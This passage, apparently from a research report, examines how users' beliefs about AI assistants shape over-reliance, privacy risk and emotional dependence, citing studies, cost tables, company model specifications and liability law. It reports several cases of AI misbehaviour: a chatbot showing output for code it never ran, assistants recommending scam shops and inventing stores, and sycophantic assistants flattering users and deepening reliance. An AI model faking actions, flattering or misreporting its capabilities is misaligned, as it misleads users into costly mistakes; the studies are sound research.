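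Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing. People mostly ask assistants about things they do not know. The effects of bad financial advice may take years to show, a failed job application has many possible causes, and nobody may ever settle who was right in a family quarrel. Even recognising a mistake may do little to change users' trust. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49% said that encountering an AI's fabrications had left their trust unchanged, while 31% reported a significant loss. Some of those who lost trust apparently did so only when the survey showed them an example.

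The experiments probably overstate how often people act on wrong answers in daily life. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, offered participants nothing extra for being right, and used students at a single university for the first three experiments. They also told participants not to consult outside sources, even though checking them is how people who think of the assistant as a search engine usually catch errors. The percentages are better read as a rough upper limit on u, the chance that a user acts on a wrong answer without checking it, than as an estimate.

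### When the assistant really does search or calculate

Many assistants can run code and search the web, so a user who believes that answers are calculated or looked up can be right about one answer and wrong about the next. An assistant may run a short program to work out the tenant's rent for 17 days, then answer her next question, about her notice period, from memory.

O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for misplaced expectations in 500 Python programming conversations with a free chatbot that could neither search the web nor run code. In 50 of them, at least two researchers agreed that the user might have expected something the chatbot could not do. Twenty involved web access, as when a user gave the address of a dataset and asked for a program to process it. In 14, users asked for work that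 would require running the program to check, such as removing every error. Seven required calculating the value of an algebraic expression, and in four, users asked the chatbot to run a program or report its output.

One user asked a chatbot for "75%" as an exponential. The chatbot wrote some code and showed an output of 2.117, although it hadn't run any code. The number happens to be correct for e to the power of 0.75, so a user who thought the chatbot was a calculator would have become more confident in that false belief.

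Requests like these are indirect evidence of what users believe. Someone may paste in a web address to see what happens, and someone who demands code without errors may just be asking firmly. When three more researchers labelled a sample of the conversations, their agreement with the original labels was modest.

The same expectation can also be right for one product and wrong for another that looks almost identical. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of GPT-4's code interpreter, which OpenAI released in 2023, first as an option for paying subscribers and later by default. Whether a user was right to expect one depended on the date and the subscription. They suggest that products should show which commonly expected features are missing, and should do so outside the chat because a model may misreport its own abilities and actions.

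Unlike the tenant, a programmer can get the prompt feedback that participants in the experiments needed, because a script that relies on guesses about a web page will often fail as soon as someone runs it. But a programmer who mistakes simulated output for the output of a real run may not run the script.

Even when an answer cites a real page from a web search, the page may not support the answer or may be unreliable. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 45% of more than 3,000 answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had problems with sourcing. These figures are over a year old and may overstate the problems in current products. On questions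 about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in an earlier study to 37%.

In a more recent test, in September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) summarises the results, which The Verge reported in November. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Some of the sites impersonated real retailers and others sold knock-offs. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% gave it without comment and 9% warned against it.

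Antipov (2026) gives a fuller account in Russian, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, and puts the total at 6,795 answers. About 9% of them contained a risky site, rising to 16% for questions about international delivery and regional sites. Roughly one answer in 20 recommended a risky site. The assistants sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. Perplexity once described an unrelated site as the clothing brand Stüssy's official shop and guaranteed that its goods were genuine.

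Podqi has a commercial interest in finding such sites, and it counted abandoned web addresses as risky because scammers might take them over. It also used prepared questions instead of following real shoppers, so the test didn't measure how many people lost money. The share of risky answers fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month, which suggests any single figure will soon be out of date. But the danger is real. TechSpot describes copies of two British retailers' sites, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, that appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. Such sites take orders, deliver nothing and steal card details.

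Search can also pass on planted falsehoods. Fractl put an invented company into simulated search results, and according to ConsumerAffairs some models recommended it in up to 100% of test runs.

A user who thinks the assistant works like a search engine usually checks an answer by opening the page. That lets her see whether the assistant reported a news story correctly, but it works badly against fake shops. Scammers build these to look right, so opening one is likely to reassure her. To catch the fake, she would have to find the brand's web address some other way, and she has little reason to do that if she thinks the assistant has already searched for it.

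### Bare figures, links, doubts and working

An assistant can give the same fact as a bare figure, with a source, with a note of doubt or with its working. The table shows how each form is likely to affect the two kinds of user. Its entries are inferred from the evidence above, because none of these studies grouped people by their beliefs about the assistant and then varied the form of the answer.

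| What the assistant gives | Calculator believer | Search-engine believer |
|---|---|---|
| A bare figure | Riskiest, because it looks like a finished result | Less risky, because she may ask where it came from |
| A link | Mostly reassurance, as she is unlikely to open it | Safer if the page can settle the question, riskier if the page is itself the trap |
| A named source without a link | Mostly reassurance | Risky, because an invented source seems merely hard to find |
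| Stated doubt | Safer if it tells her that nothing was calculated | Safer if it tells her that no source turned up |
| Shown working | Safer if code really ran, riskier if it only looks that way | Little help with a fact that needs a source |

References protect only users who check them. Ryser and colleagues cite research in which users tended to trust answers with references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones, though their trust fell once they checked. Adding sources to every answer could therefore make users who think of the assistant as a search engine safer, but leave those who think of it as a calculator more confident in the same mistakes.

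Warnings seem to need to be specific to work. In a test of eight AI search tools, Columbia Journalism Review found that their authoritative tone could make it difficult to tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones, which suggests that expressing some doubt would help. But in the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the instructions warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically. In the second, 89% still followed the always-wrong model on the last question. Every participant got the warning, so the experiment cannot show whether it had any effect, but it was plainly not enough. "I have not run this calculation" or "I found no record of this case" would contradict the particular belief that misleads the user. Schwartz could more easily have explained away a general notice that AI makes mistakes than a statement that ChatGPT had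 not searched for anything.

Showing the working can lead people to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line statement of the adviser's answer, while others had a conversation in which the model could argue its case. Among people who got no feedback and who disagreed with the adviser in the first four rounds, the bare statement persuaded 32% when the answer was wrong and 25% when it was right. The conversation persuaded 48% when the answer was wrong and 81% when it was right. Argument thus raised over-reliance from 32% to 48% but cut under-reliance from 75% to 19%. With the rent and the adviser's fee from the lease example, the expected-cost formula gives argument the lower cost as long as fewer than about 15% of answers are wrong.

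That threshold is only a rough guide, because a conversation contains more than the steps of a calculation. The models also flattered people, and flattery early in a conversation was associated with greater success at persuading them. For a sum, an assistant can run code and show the result, which is better than an argument. The software around the model should label the result as coming from code that was run, since a model can write "2.117" under a piece of code without running it.

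## When the assistant is treated as a confidant

Suppose the tenant is deciding whether to leave her partner. She describes a year of arguments, and the assistant replies, "You should leave him." Whether that reply harms her depends a great deal on what she thinks the assistant is. Links and labelled calculations would not help her with this decision.

If she wanted a list of things to consider, she will probably find the reply odd. It gives no reasons, so she may ask for some, or for the case for staying, and treat it as one opinion to weigh. If she sees the assistant as a trusted friend, the same four words can settle the matter, because she may take them as the judgment of someone who knows her well, although the assistant has heard only her side. A human friend might say the same thing, but would probably have met the man and would be around afterwards to help her move.

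A user who sees the assistant as a friend risks three kinds of harm, even if the assistant makes no factual errors. She may let it judge for her, tell it secrets without knowing who can read them, or come to depend on it, so that after her next quarrel she turns to the assistant instead of her sister.

### Asking for a verdict

The usual measure of over-reliance doesn't work for personal advice, because nobody can mark "You should leave him" right or wrong. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) looks instead at what users ask for, and compares personal questions put to an assistant with those that ancient Greeks took to the oracle at Delphi. It argues that the old oracles helped mainly by making people think, since the answers were ambiguous and visitors had to interpret them. Even a coin toss can do this, and the paper cites research in which people's feelings about how a coin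 landed reflected what they had preferred beforehand. An assistant replies at once with a specific, confident answer that often sides with the user, which leaves her much less to work out.

Cheng and colleagues sort personal questions by task and by whether the user asks the assistant to do the judging. Each of the four tasks has an oracle role and an alternative, for eight roles in total. The examples below are invented for the tenant.

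| Task | Oracle role | What she might ask | Alternative role | What she might ask instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter | "Is he still angry, going by this text?" | Contextualizer | "How else could I read this text?" |
| Judging conduct | Evaluator | "Was I unfair to him last night?" | Deliberator | "How might each of us see last night?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker | "Should I leave him?" | Strategist | "What are my options, and where might each lead?" |
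| Writing | Ghost-writer | "Write to him and say I'm moving out" | Editor | "Here's my message to him. Make it kinder" |

The roles classify users' questions without measuring how the answers affect them. Someone who asks "Should I leave him?" may ignore the answer, and someone who asks for options may take the first. The researchers also do not say which judgments people should keep for themselves, and some delegation, such as letting an assistant word an excuse for missing a party, hardly reduces a person's autonomy. They excluded messages that only describe the user's situation or feelings, because these do not show whether the user wants a verdict. A user could therefore confide in an assistant every night without any of those messages counting as oracle use.

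There is less direct evidence that verdicts do harm than that people ask for them. Cheng and colleagues do not measure harm themselves, but they cite an experiment in which people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic assistant became less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also cite an analysis of real conversations, which found that users sometimes gave higher ratings to exchanges that weakened their control, such as those where the assistant wrote a delicate personal message for them word for word. If this finding holds, a developer who relies on users' ratings may miss this kind of harm, or even train the assistant to do more of it.

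### How often people ask

To count the roles, Cheng and colleagues had a language model label users' messages. Its labels agreed with those of two human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. They first applied the model to nearly 69,000 prompts from two public collections of conversations. When people were choosing what to do or writing something, about half of their questions called for a verdict. When they asked about someone's motives or whether someone had behaved well, more than 90% did, so people seem rarely to ask an assistant for several interpretations of, say, a text message.

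People who agree to make their conversations public may not be typical, so the researchers also asked for private ones. Fifty-two Americans donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of personal questions in which users asked for a verdict rose steadily over the period. Users made more requests to interpret and more requests to decide, relative to other personal questions, and fewer requests for options.

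The size of that rise is uncertain. As a share of all messages, oracle use went from 7.3% in the earliest three months to 13.0% in the latest three, an increase that could be due to chance. The earliest three months contain 82 messages from three people, while the latest three contain 23,714 messages from all 52. The donors were also heavy users, because the researchers accepted only people who regularly discussed personal matters with an assistant and had held more than 50 conversations. Models also changed over these years, which may have led people to ask different questions.

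In a narrower analysis of the last two years, when there was more data, the odds of a request for a decision rose by about a third each year in messages about work and learning, but showed no clear change in messages about relationships. Requests to judge someone's conduct became more common in both groups. So these users may increasingly ask who was in the right, but there is little evidence that they increasingly ask whether to leave.

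The donors were poor judges of their own habits. Before seeing any analysis, they reported which roles they had used an assistant in and ranked them by frequency. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common role, while random guessing among the eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers. As a group, they ranked decision-making fourth when it was actually the most frequent, and asking for help with a judgment second when it was second to last. The questionnaire's wording may explain some of the gap, because "Decide what I should do" is less flattering to tick than "Help me think through possible options". Either way, developers cannot find out by asking users how many of them treat an assistant as an oracle.

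Many donors disliked what they learned about their AI use. Twenty-three said they used AI more than they wanted to, 25 thought the amount about right, and 19 planned to ask for fewer verdicts. One explained that under stress, "I tend to just ask AI to make decisions for me". The researchers tried not to suggest any harms, but in their charts they labelled oracle use "Tell me what to think or do", a description few people would like to see applied to themselves. Nobody followed up to see whether the donors changed how they used AI.

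Their stated preferences were less one-sided than their regrets. When asked how an assistant should respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and help in reaching their own conclusion, 22 leaned towards help, and six leaned towards direction. An assistant that never gave an opinion would therefore disappoint most of them.

### Does it matter that it is an AI?

Cheng and colleagues found that people asked for a verdict more often when told they were talking to an AI than when told they were talking to another person. The 520 American participants each had a decision to make, such as whether to contact a lost friend or accept a job offer. The researchers told about half that they would discuss it with an AI, and the rest with another participant. In conversations of six to eight turns, 20.0% of the messages to the AI asked for a verdict, compared with 11.1%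 of those to the supposed human. Most of the difference came from requests for a decision.

The supposed human was also a language model, which the researchers had told to play a participant. They used the same three models in both groups, and added delays to make the supposed human more convincing. The two groups therefore differed both in what they believed about their partner and in the replies they received. People may ask for fewer rulings from a model that talks like an ordinary stranger.

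Everyone wrote an opening message before receiving any reply, so only their belief about who would read it could affect it. In those messages, 29.7% of people writing to the AI asked for a verdict, compared with 26.4% of people writing to the supposed human, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With roughly 260 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of several points. But the clear gap appeared only after the replies began, so the replies may have caused much of it.

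People did not change their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI. Those who asked for at least one verdict shifted further than those who asked for none, perhaps because they were less decided to begin with.

The participants who talked to the AI had already supplied a metaphor for AI. Those with warmer metaphors were more likely to ask for a verdict. An increase of one standard deviation in warmth, roughly the gap between an average metaphor and a distinctly warm one, went with 55% higher odds of sending at least one oracle message. This is the most direct evidence that seeing an assistant as a friend goes together with handing it decisions. It does not show that the warmth comes first, because people may describe an assistant warmly because it has already given them good advice. Americans' metaphors for AI are growing warmer, which would be a concern if warmth does lead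 people to ask for verdicts.

### How an assistant becomes a confidant

Most people do not come to an assistant for comfort. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 228 Americans to think of a personal problem and rate how much they would value different kinds of support with it. They valued understanding and reassurance far more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical information roughly equally from both.

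In a second experiment, 391 people discussed a problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral version of the same model. The researchers told the sycophantic version to affirm the user's views, and made the other neutral by adding a step that deleted any validating language from its replies. People who talked to the sycophantic version felt more understood and more reassured, but no better informed. After a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant, another group expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take slightly more effort, and felt less need to raise the problem with that person.

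In the three-week main study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people, chosen to resemble the US population in age, sex and ethnicity, to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no assistant. Those with an assistant held 12 conversations about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, so that easy agreement might do harm.

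By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. They did not spend less time with other people, but they were less satisfied with those interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of seven. Friends and family seem to have compared slightly worse with an assistant that understood people without effort. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by those around them than by the assistant, by 0.56 points. That difference was 0.13 points in the sycophantic group, and the reduction statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction.

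These are small effects from a short study, and nobody knows whether they would grow or fade over a year. The study also compared two kinds of assistant, so it does not show that people who confide in a neutral one end up worse off than people who confide in none. People's mood was no better or worse with the sycophantic assistant than with the others. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, the researchers found no sign that one conversation with it made people blame the other party in a quarrel more. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that flattered people were less willing to apologise, though someone can refuse to apologise without blaming the other person any more than before.

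The effects were no stronger among people who had trusted AI advice more at the start, or among those with few friends. Protecting only the users who already see an assistant as a confidant may therefore not be enough. People who came for information could be affected just as much, because the replies helped to change how they saw the assistant. Their sense that it understood them grew over the three weeks, even though it remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

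Cheng and colleagues reanalysed the conversations of the 1,015 people who had used an assistant in the three-week study. Requests for a verdict made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic assistant, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced (neutral) one. Flattery therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because people asked for verdicts about as often when the assistant argued with them. The sycophantic and challenging versions both took a position. People increasingly asked the sycophantic version to interpret their lives and the challenging version to judge their conduct.

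The difference amounts to about one message in a hundred. Oracle use rose somewhat with both assistants over the three weeks, but significantly only with the sycophantic one, which is weak evidence that the two trends differ. Because the researchers assigned the assistants at random, this is still better evidence of cause than the donated histories. A developer who removes flattery but lets the assistant keep giving firm opinions about users' marriages may not reduce how often users ask for verdicts.

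### Who else can read the conversation

When a user confides in the assistant, she has already disclosed the information before it replies, so even a perfect answer cannot undo that. The risk depends on where the information goes, and users have very different ideas about this.

In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked interviewees to book a hotel through Google's Gemini and through ChatGPT, using invented personal details, and then to draw where they thought the information went. Gemini passed the request to another Google service, while ChatGPT passed it to Expedia, a separate company. The interviewees differed in the role they gave the chatbot, and some thought of it as a representative of its parent company.

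Participants trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more and had fewer concerns about it, although people usually trust a single company with their data more than a chain of companies. Wang and colleagues attribute this to participants' simpler and more consistent picture of the ChatGPT arrangement. A simple picture can be wrong, and users may feel safest with the product whose data flows they have thought about least. The interviews took place when these booking features were still experimental, and people may think differently about discussing a failing marriage than about booking a hotel.

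A user who treats the assistant as a confidant probably has an even simpler mental model, which includes only herself and the assistant. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a chatbot as more human-like worried less about privacy and felt more comfortable disclosing things. A human-like manner may therefore lead users to share secrets without making those secrets any safer. Among the 52 people who donated their histories to Cheng and colleagues, 58% said they turned to AI partly because it felt less judgmental than a person. That is a good reason to speak freely about something shameful, but users can't infer from it who keeps the record of the conversation.

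Many legal systems protect what people tell a lawyer, and often what they tell a doctor or therapist. This protection depends on the professional relationship, so users cannot assume that it covers a commercial assistant, even if the conversation feels like counselling. Privacy law and the company's own terms may limit how it uses the logs, but they do not generally prevent a court from ordering the company to keep them or hand them over. In May 2025, for example, a US judge in the *New York Times* copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users with no involvement in the case had asked it to delete. The law varies by country and is still changing, so a developer would need legal advice for each place where it sells the product.

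Users still have good reason to tell an assistant personal details. The tenant will get a better answer about her lease if she mentions that her partner's name is on it, and better advice about leaving if she mentions that she is afraid of him. An accurate idea of the risks would help her decide what to share. If she knew that the product kept her words and that other people might one day read them, she could leave out his name, use a temporary chat if the product offers one, or decide that the help was worth the risk.

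### Emotional dependence

Surveys of how many people confide in assistants give very different figures, mainly because their questions cover different things. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. But *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 school students surveyed in England had used a chatbot for mental health support. *One in three use AI for emotional support* (Techworld BD, 2025) cites a survey of British adults by the government's AI Security Institute, in which a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. That figure includes voice assistants such as Alexa, and only one person in 25 used AI this way daily.

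Using an AI as a confidant does not necessarily mean depending on it. In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had made them lonelier, or something else had caused both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. In most countries, people with an AI companion tended to rate the relationship as middling. A survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, gives more cause for concern. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that over a third of the young people Young Life surveyed in 11 countries had an AI companion, and that most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

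Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has published a report on AI companions called *Artificial Intimacy*. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) discusses the report alongside Ofcom's finding that 81% of British children aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months. The article warns that a private conversation can reinforce whatever a child already believes. It cites tests of ten AI systems by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism. In conversations about hateful beliefs, the mainstream systems became more likely to give harmful replies as the conversation went on, and dedicated companions did worse than general-purpose assistants. People who confide tend to talk at length, so a safety test that asks only one question could miss this. The tests used scripted prompts, though, and did not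 involve real children.

It is disputed whether such bonds amount to attachment or addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers concluded that people form personally meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, and that their involvement varies widely. But the studies did not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. With so few studies, this is more a reason not to call users addicted than evidence that none are.

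Julian De Freitas thinks that attachment theory does explain these relationships, according to a summary of his argument by Harvard Business School's AI Institute. He argues that AI companions engage the same psychological systems that govern how people give and receive care. A study reported in *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) gives this some support, because some users grieved when an update changed their companion's personality. But people also grieve for things they are not attached to in the psychological sense, so grief alone cannot settle the dispute.

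Developers can act before psychologists agree. If some users grieve over an update, changing an assistant's manner can hurt people even when every answer improves, so it would be sensible to announce such changes in advance. It would also be sensible to watch for signs that someone has stopped turning to other people, whatever the condition ends up being called. Severe cases deserve separate attention. Ibrahim and colleagues mention conversations that fed delusions or suicidal thoughts, and averages from a three-week study of ordinary adults are little help in estimating how often those happen.

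Confiding in an assistant also does people good. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that AI companions can improve mood and reduce loneliness. Of their donors, 81% valued being able to reach an assistant whenever they needed to. Most also said that it gave them new perspectives or a clearer understanding of their situation, although they underestimated how often they asked it to decide. Research on writing has found that putting a painful experience into words can itself help. This benefit may not depend much on the quality of the reply. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) reports that help and harm can occur together.

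For most people, an assistant seems to add to human support more than replace it. Nearly all the English students who used chatbots for their mental health also got help elsewhere, and about two-thirds of them still wanted more help. An assistant that refused to discuss personal matters would remove one of these students' sources of support without getting them any more human help.

In the expected-cost formula, V stood for the harm that an answer does even when it is correct. V should instead be the net harm, which is negative when a conversation does more good than harm. An evening with the assistant may keep the tenant from having a better conversation with her sister, who lives nearby. But talking to the assistant may greatly help someone who has nobody to call at three in the morning, even if it says little more than that the decision can wait until daylight.

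## Choosing and testing a default for users whose beliefs are unknown

A developer has to choose an assistant's default behaviour before any user has typed anything. Suppose three users ask about a lease: one thinks the assistant works like a calculator, one thinks it works like a search engine, and one distrusts it. All three will get the same kind of answer, and whichever kind the developer picks will serve some of them worse than others.

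### Lowest average or best worst case

Suppose half of an assistant's users are calculator believers, 30% are search-engine believers and 20% are sceptics. The invented figures from the lease example give these expected costs for a plain answer and for one with a warning to check it.

| User | Share | Plain answer | With a warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator believer | 50% | 95 | 69.5 | −25.5 |
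| Search-engine believer | 30% | 69.5 | 69.5 | 0 |
| Sceptic | 20% | 52.5 | 68.5 | +16 |
| Average | | 78.85 | 69.3 | −9.55 |

The table assumes that the warning does not affect search-engine believers, but the result is fairly robust to that assumption. If the warning only made them reject more right answers, and caught none of their mistakes, their r would have to rise from 0.1 to more than 0.43 before the warning did harm on average.

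The developer could choose the default with the lowest average loss, or the one with the smallest loss for the worst-off group, a rule that decision theorists call minimax. Here both rules favour the warning, which cuts the largest loss from 95 to 69.5. The two rules disagree when sceptics are common. The warning reduces each calculator believer's loss by 25.5 and increases each sceptic's by 16, so it lowers the average loss only when there are more than about 0.63 calculator believers per sceptic. With 10% calculator believers, 30% search-engine believers and 60% sceptics, the warning raises the average loss from 61.85 under a plain answer to 68.9. Minimax would still favour the warning, because calculator believers lose 95 each under a plain answer, however few of them there are.

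The economist John Harsanyi defended judging options by their averages by imagining someone who must choose before she knows whose place she will take. If she is equally likely to be anyone, her best choice is the option with the lowest average harm. The philosopher John Rawls started from a similar thought experiment and concluded that people would guard against the worst position instead, though he was writing about the basic institutions of a society.

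Each rule also has a practical weakness. Averaging depends on the share of users who hold each belief, and survey estimates of these shares are unreliable because answers change with how researchers ask. Minimax doesn't need the shares, but under it a belief held by one user in ten thousand can determine how the assistant treats everyone else.

A reasonable compromise is to limit how much any group may lose, then choose the default with the lowest average loss within that limit. The limit should be strict where a mistake is irreversible. If a user who trusts the assistant like a calculator takes a dangerous dose of medicine, her hospital bill may be less than the total that many sceptics spend on unnecessary advice, but few people would accept the harm to her to save them that money. The average should also weight each group by the number of answers it receives, not the number of people in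 it, since someone who asks 40 questions a day encounters the default 40 times.

No single default suits every question either. If a mistake causes a loss of 200 instead of 2,000, the warning raises the average loss from 19 to about 25.7. The sceptic is then the worst-placed user, and the warning raises their loss from 48 to 66.7, so both rules favour the plain answer. With the original shares, the warning reduces the average loss only when a mistake causes a loss of more than about 945. A developer could therefore include the warning for questions about notice periods and omit it for questions about museum opening hours. Warning only the users who need it would be better still, if the assistant could identify them.

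### Behaviours that need no trade-off

Some behaviours help one group without harming another, so a developer can adopt them without knowing how common each belief is. The table sorts a few behaviours by their likely effects on people who see the assistant as a calculator, a search engine or a confidant, and on sceptics. The entries are inferences from the studies of reliance and personal advice, since nobody has tested all the behaviours on all the groups.

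| Behaviour | Whom it helps | Whom it may harm |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether it opened a source or ran code | Calculator and search-engine believers, who might otherwise assume it had; sceptics, who get a reason to accept a checked answer | Nobody, if the statement is true |
| Naming the document that settles the question, such as the lease | Anyone willing to check | Nobody, if the document exists |
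| Saying that it has heard one side of a quarrel | Confidants | Nobody |
| Putting the same warning on every answer | Calculator believers, when stakes are high | Sceptics |
| Adding a link to every answer | Search-engine believers who open it | Calculator believers, whom it reassures |
| Giving a one-line verdict on a personal question | People collecting opinions | Confidants |
| Refusing personal questions | Some people who would have handed over a decision | People with nobody else to ask |

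The behaviours in the first three rows are safe under every belief. Each gives the user a true, specific fact about the answer she is reading, so she can benefit without having the right mental model. But they take up space, and a user who sees three such remarks in every reply may stop reading them. The first also requires the software around the model to record what happened.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

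OpenAI's public rulebook, the Model Spec, addresses many of these issues. The company revised it on 29 October 2026 around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes truthfulness about what the model knows, what it does and where it is uncertain. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how the model should handle false premises. A user who asks an assistant to "check your database" may be relying on a false premise.

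*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made. By that standard, an assistant could ask the tenant how she might see things in a month, but it could not conclude that deep down she wants to leave.

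Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A tenant who replies "just tell me what to do" is a difficult case, because she has asked for a verdict but giving one may not support her agency.

The Spec also ranks its rules by who can change them. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation. A user can override a user-level rule by asking explicitly, while hints in the context can be enough to override a guideline. A rule's rank therefore determines how much evidence about a user the model needs before it departs from the default. Approaching questions objectively is one of the stronger defaults. Newsroom America reports that a user may ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from a guess about what the user wants to hear.

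In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even if the user sees the assistant as a companion. The guidance that OpenAI retired a year later was mostly about style.

Anthropic relies less on ranked rules and more on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values the company wants its model Claude to have. Under it, Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should not flatter people or try to increase their reliance on it for its own sake. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who wants a working program may not want to learn how to write one, but a student might. Claude can support someone who relies on it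 emotionally while helping them find other support in their life.

This test of reflection fits the confidant better than any measure of accuracy, but it is hard to apply during a conversation because people may not have reflected yet. Many of the donors Cheng and colleagues studied regretted habits they noticed only when they saw their own records.

Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Defaults can also differ between plans within one product. On the day OpenAI published the revision, it made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for people who were on the free and cheapest plans or not signed in, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Plus and Pro subscribers got the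 change only in the fallback model available after they reached their message limits.

### What the law lets users expect

Product liability law has long judged safety partly by what users expect. In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 replaces rules from 1985 and covers products, explicitly including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, how the maker presents the product, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, whether it can keep learning after release, and any special needs of the group it is meant for.

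The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, so a user who sincerely believed that an assistant never made mistakes would not win on that ground alone. But the developer can raise the standard by advertising the assistant as an expert adviser. Presentation in this legal sense overlaps with Norman's system image. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. Since many adults in a survey took an AI for a database, a developer would struggle to call that mistake unforeseeable. According to the directive's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. So even if the cost calculation favours a warning, it may do little to protect the developer in court.

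Much of the harm from bad answers lies outside the directive. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the tenant could not use it to recover her extra month's rent.

The directive also does not treat information as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice decided that a newspaper was not defective even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who did so had a toxic reaction. Courts have not settled whether an assistant's wrong dose is more like that column or a malfunctioning machine. In May 2025 a US federal judge made a similar distinction in a case against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. She let product liability claims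 proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas and expressions in its conversations.

American states differ in how they judge a product's design. Some ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weigh its risks against its benefits, often asking whether a safer design was available, which is closer to comparing average losses. California allows a claimant to use either test. Under either one, a sceptic who ignores good answers has no obvious claim, because the product did not injure him. A developer that thinks only about lawsuits will therefore consider over-reliance but not under-reliance, and will probably warn too much.

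### Separate products for separate uses

A developer can split the product by use instead of looking for one default to suit everybody. Norman thought it fairly easy to convey a consistent model of a specialised tool, and OpenAI already separates ChatGPT's Chat from Work and from Codex, its programming product. Releasebot reports that since 24 November 2026 OpenAI has also offered healthcare versions of its models that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and return findings with citations. A user who treats such a tool as a search engine is closer to the truth than one who treats a general assistant that way, and a developer can give the tool defaults suited to high stakes without burdening people who want a recipe.

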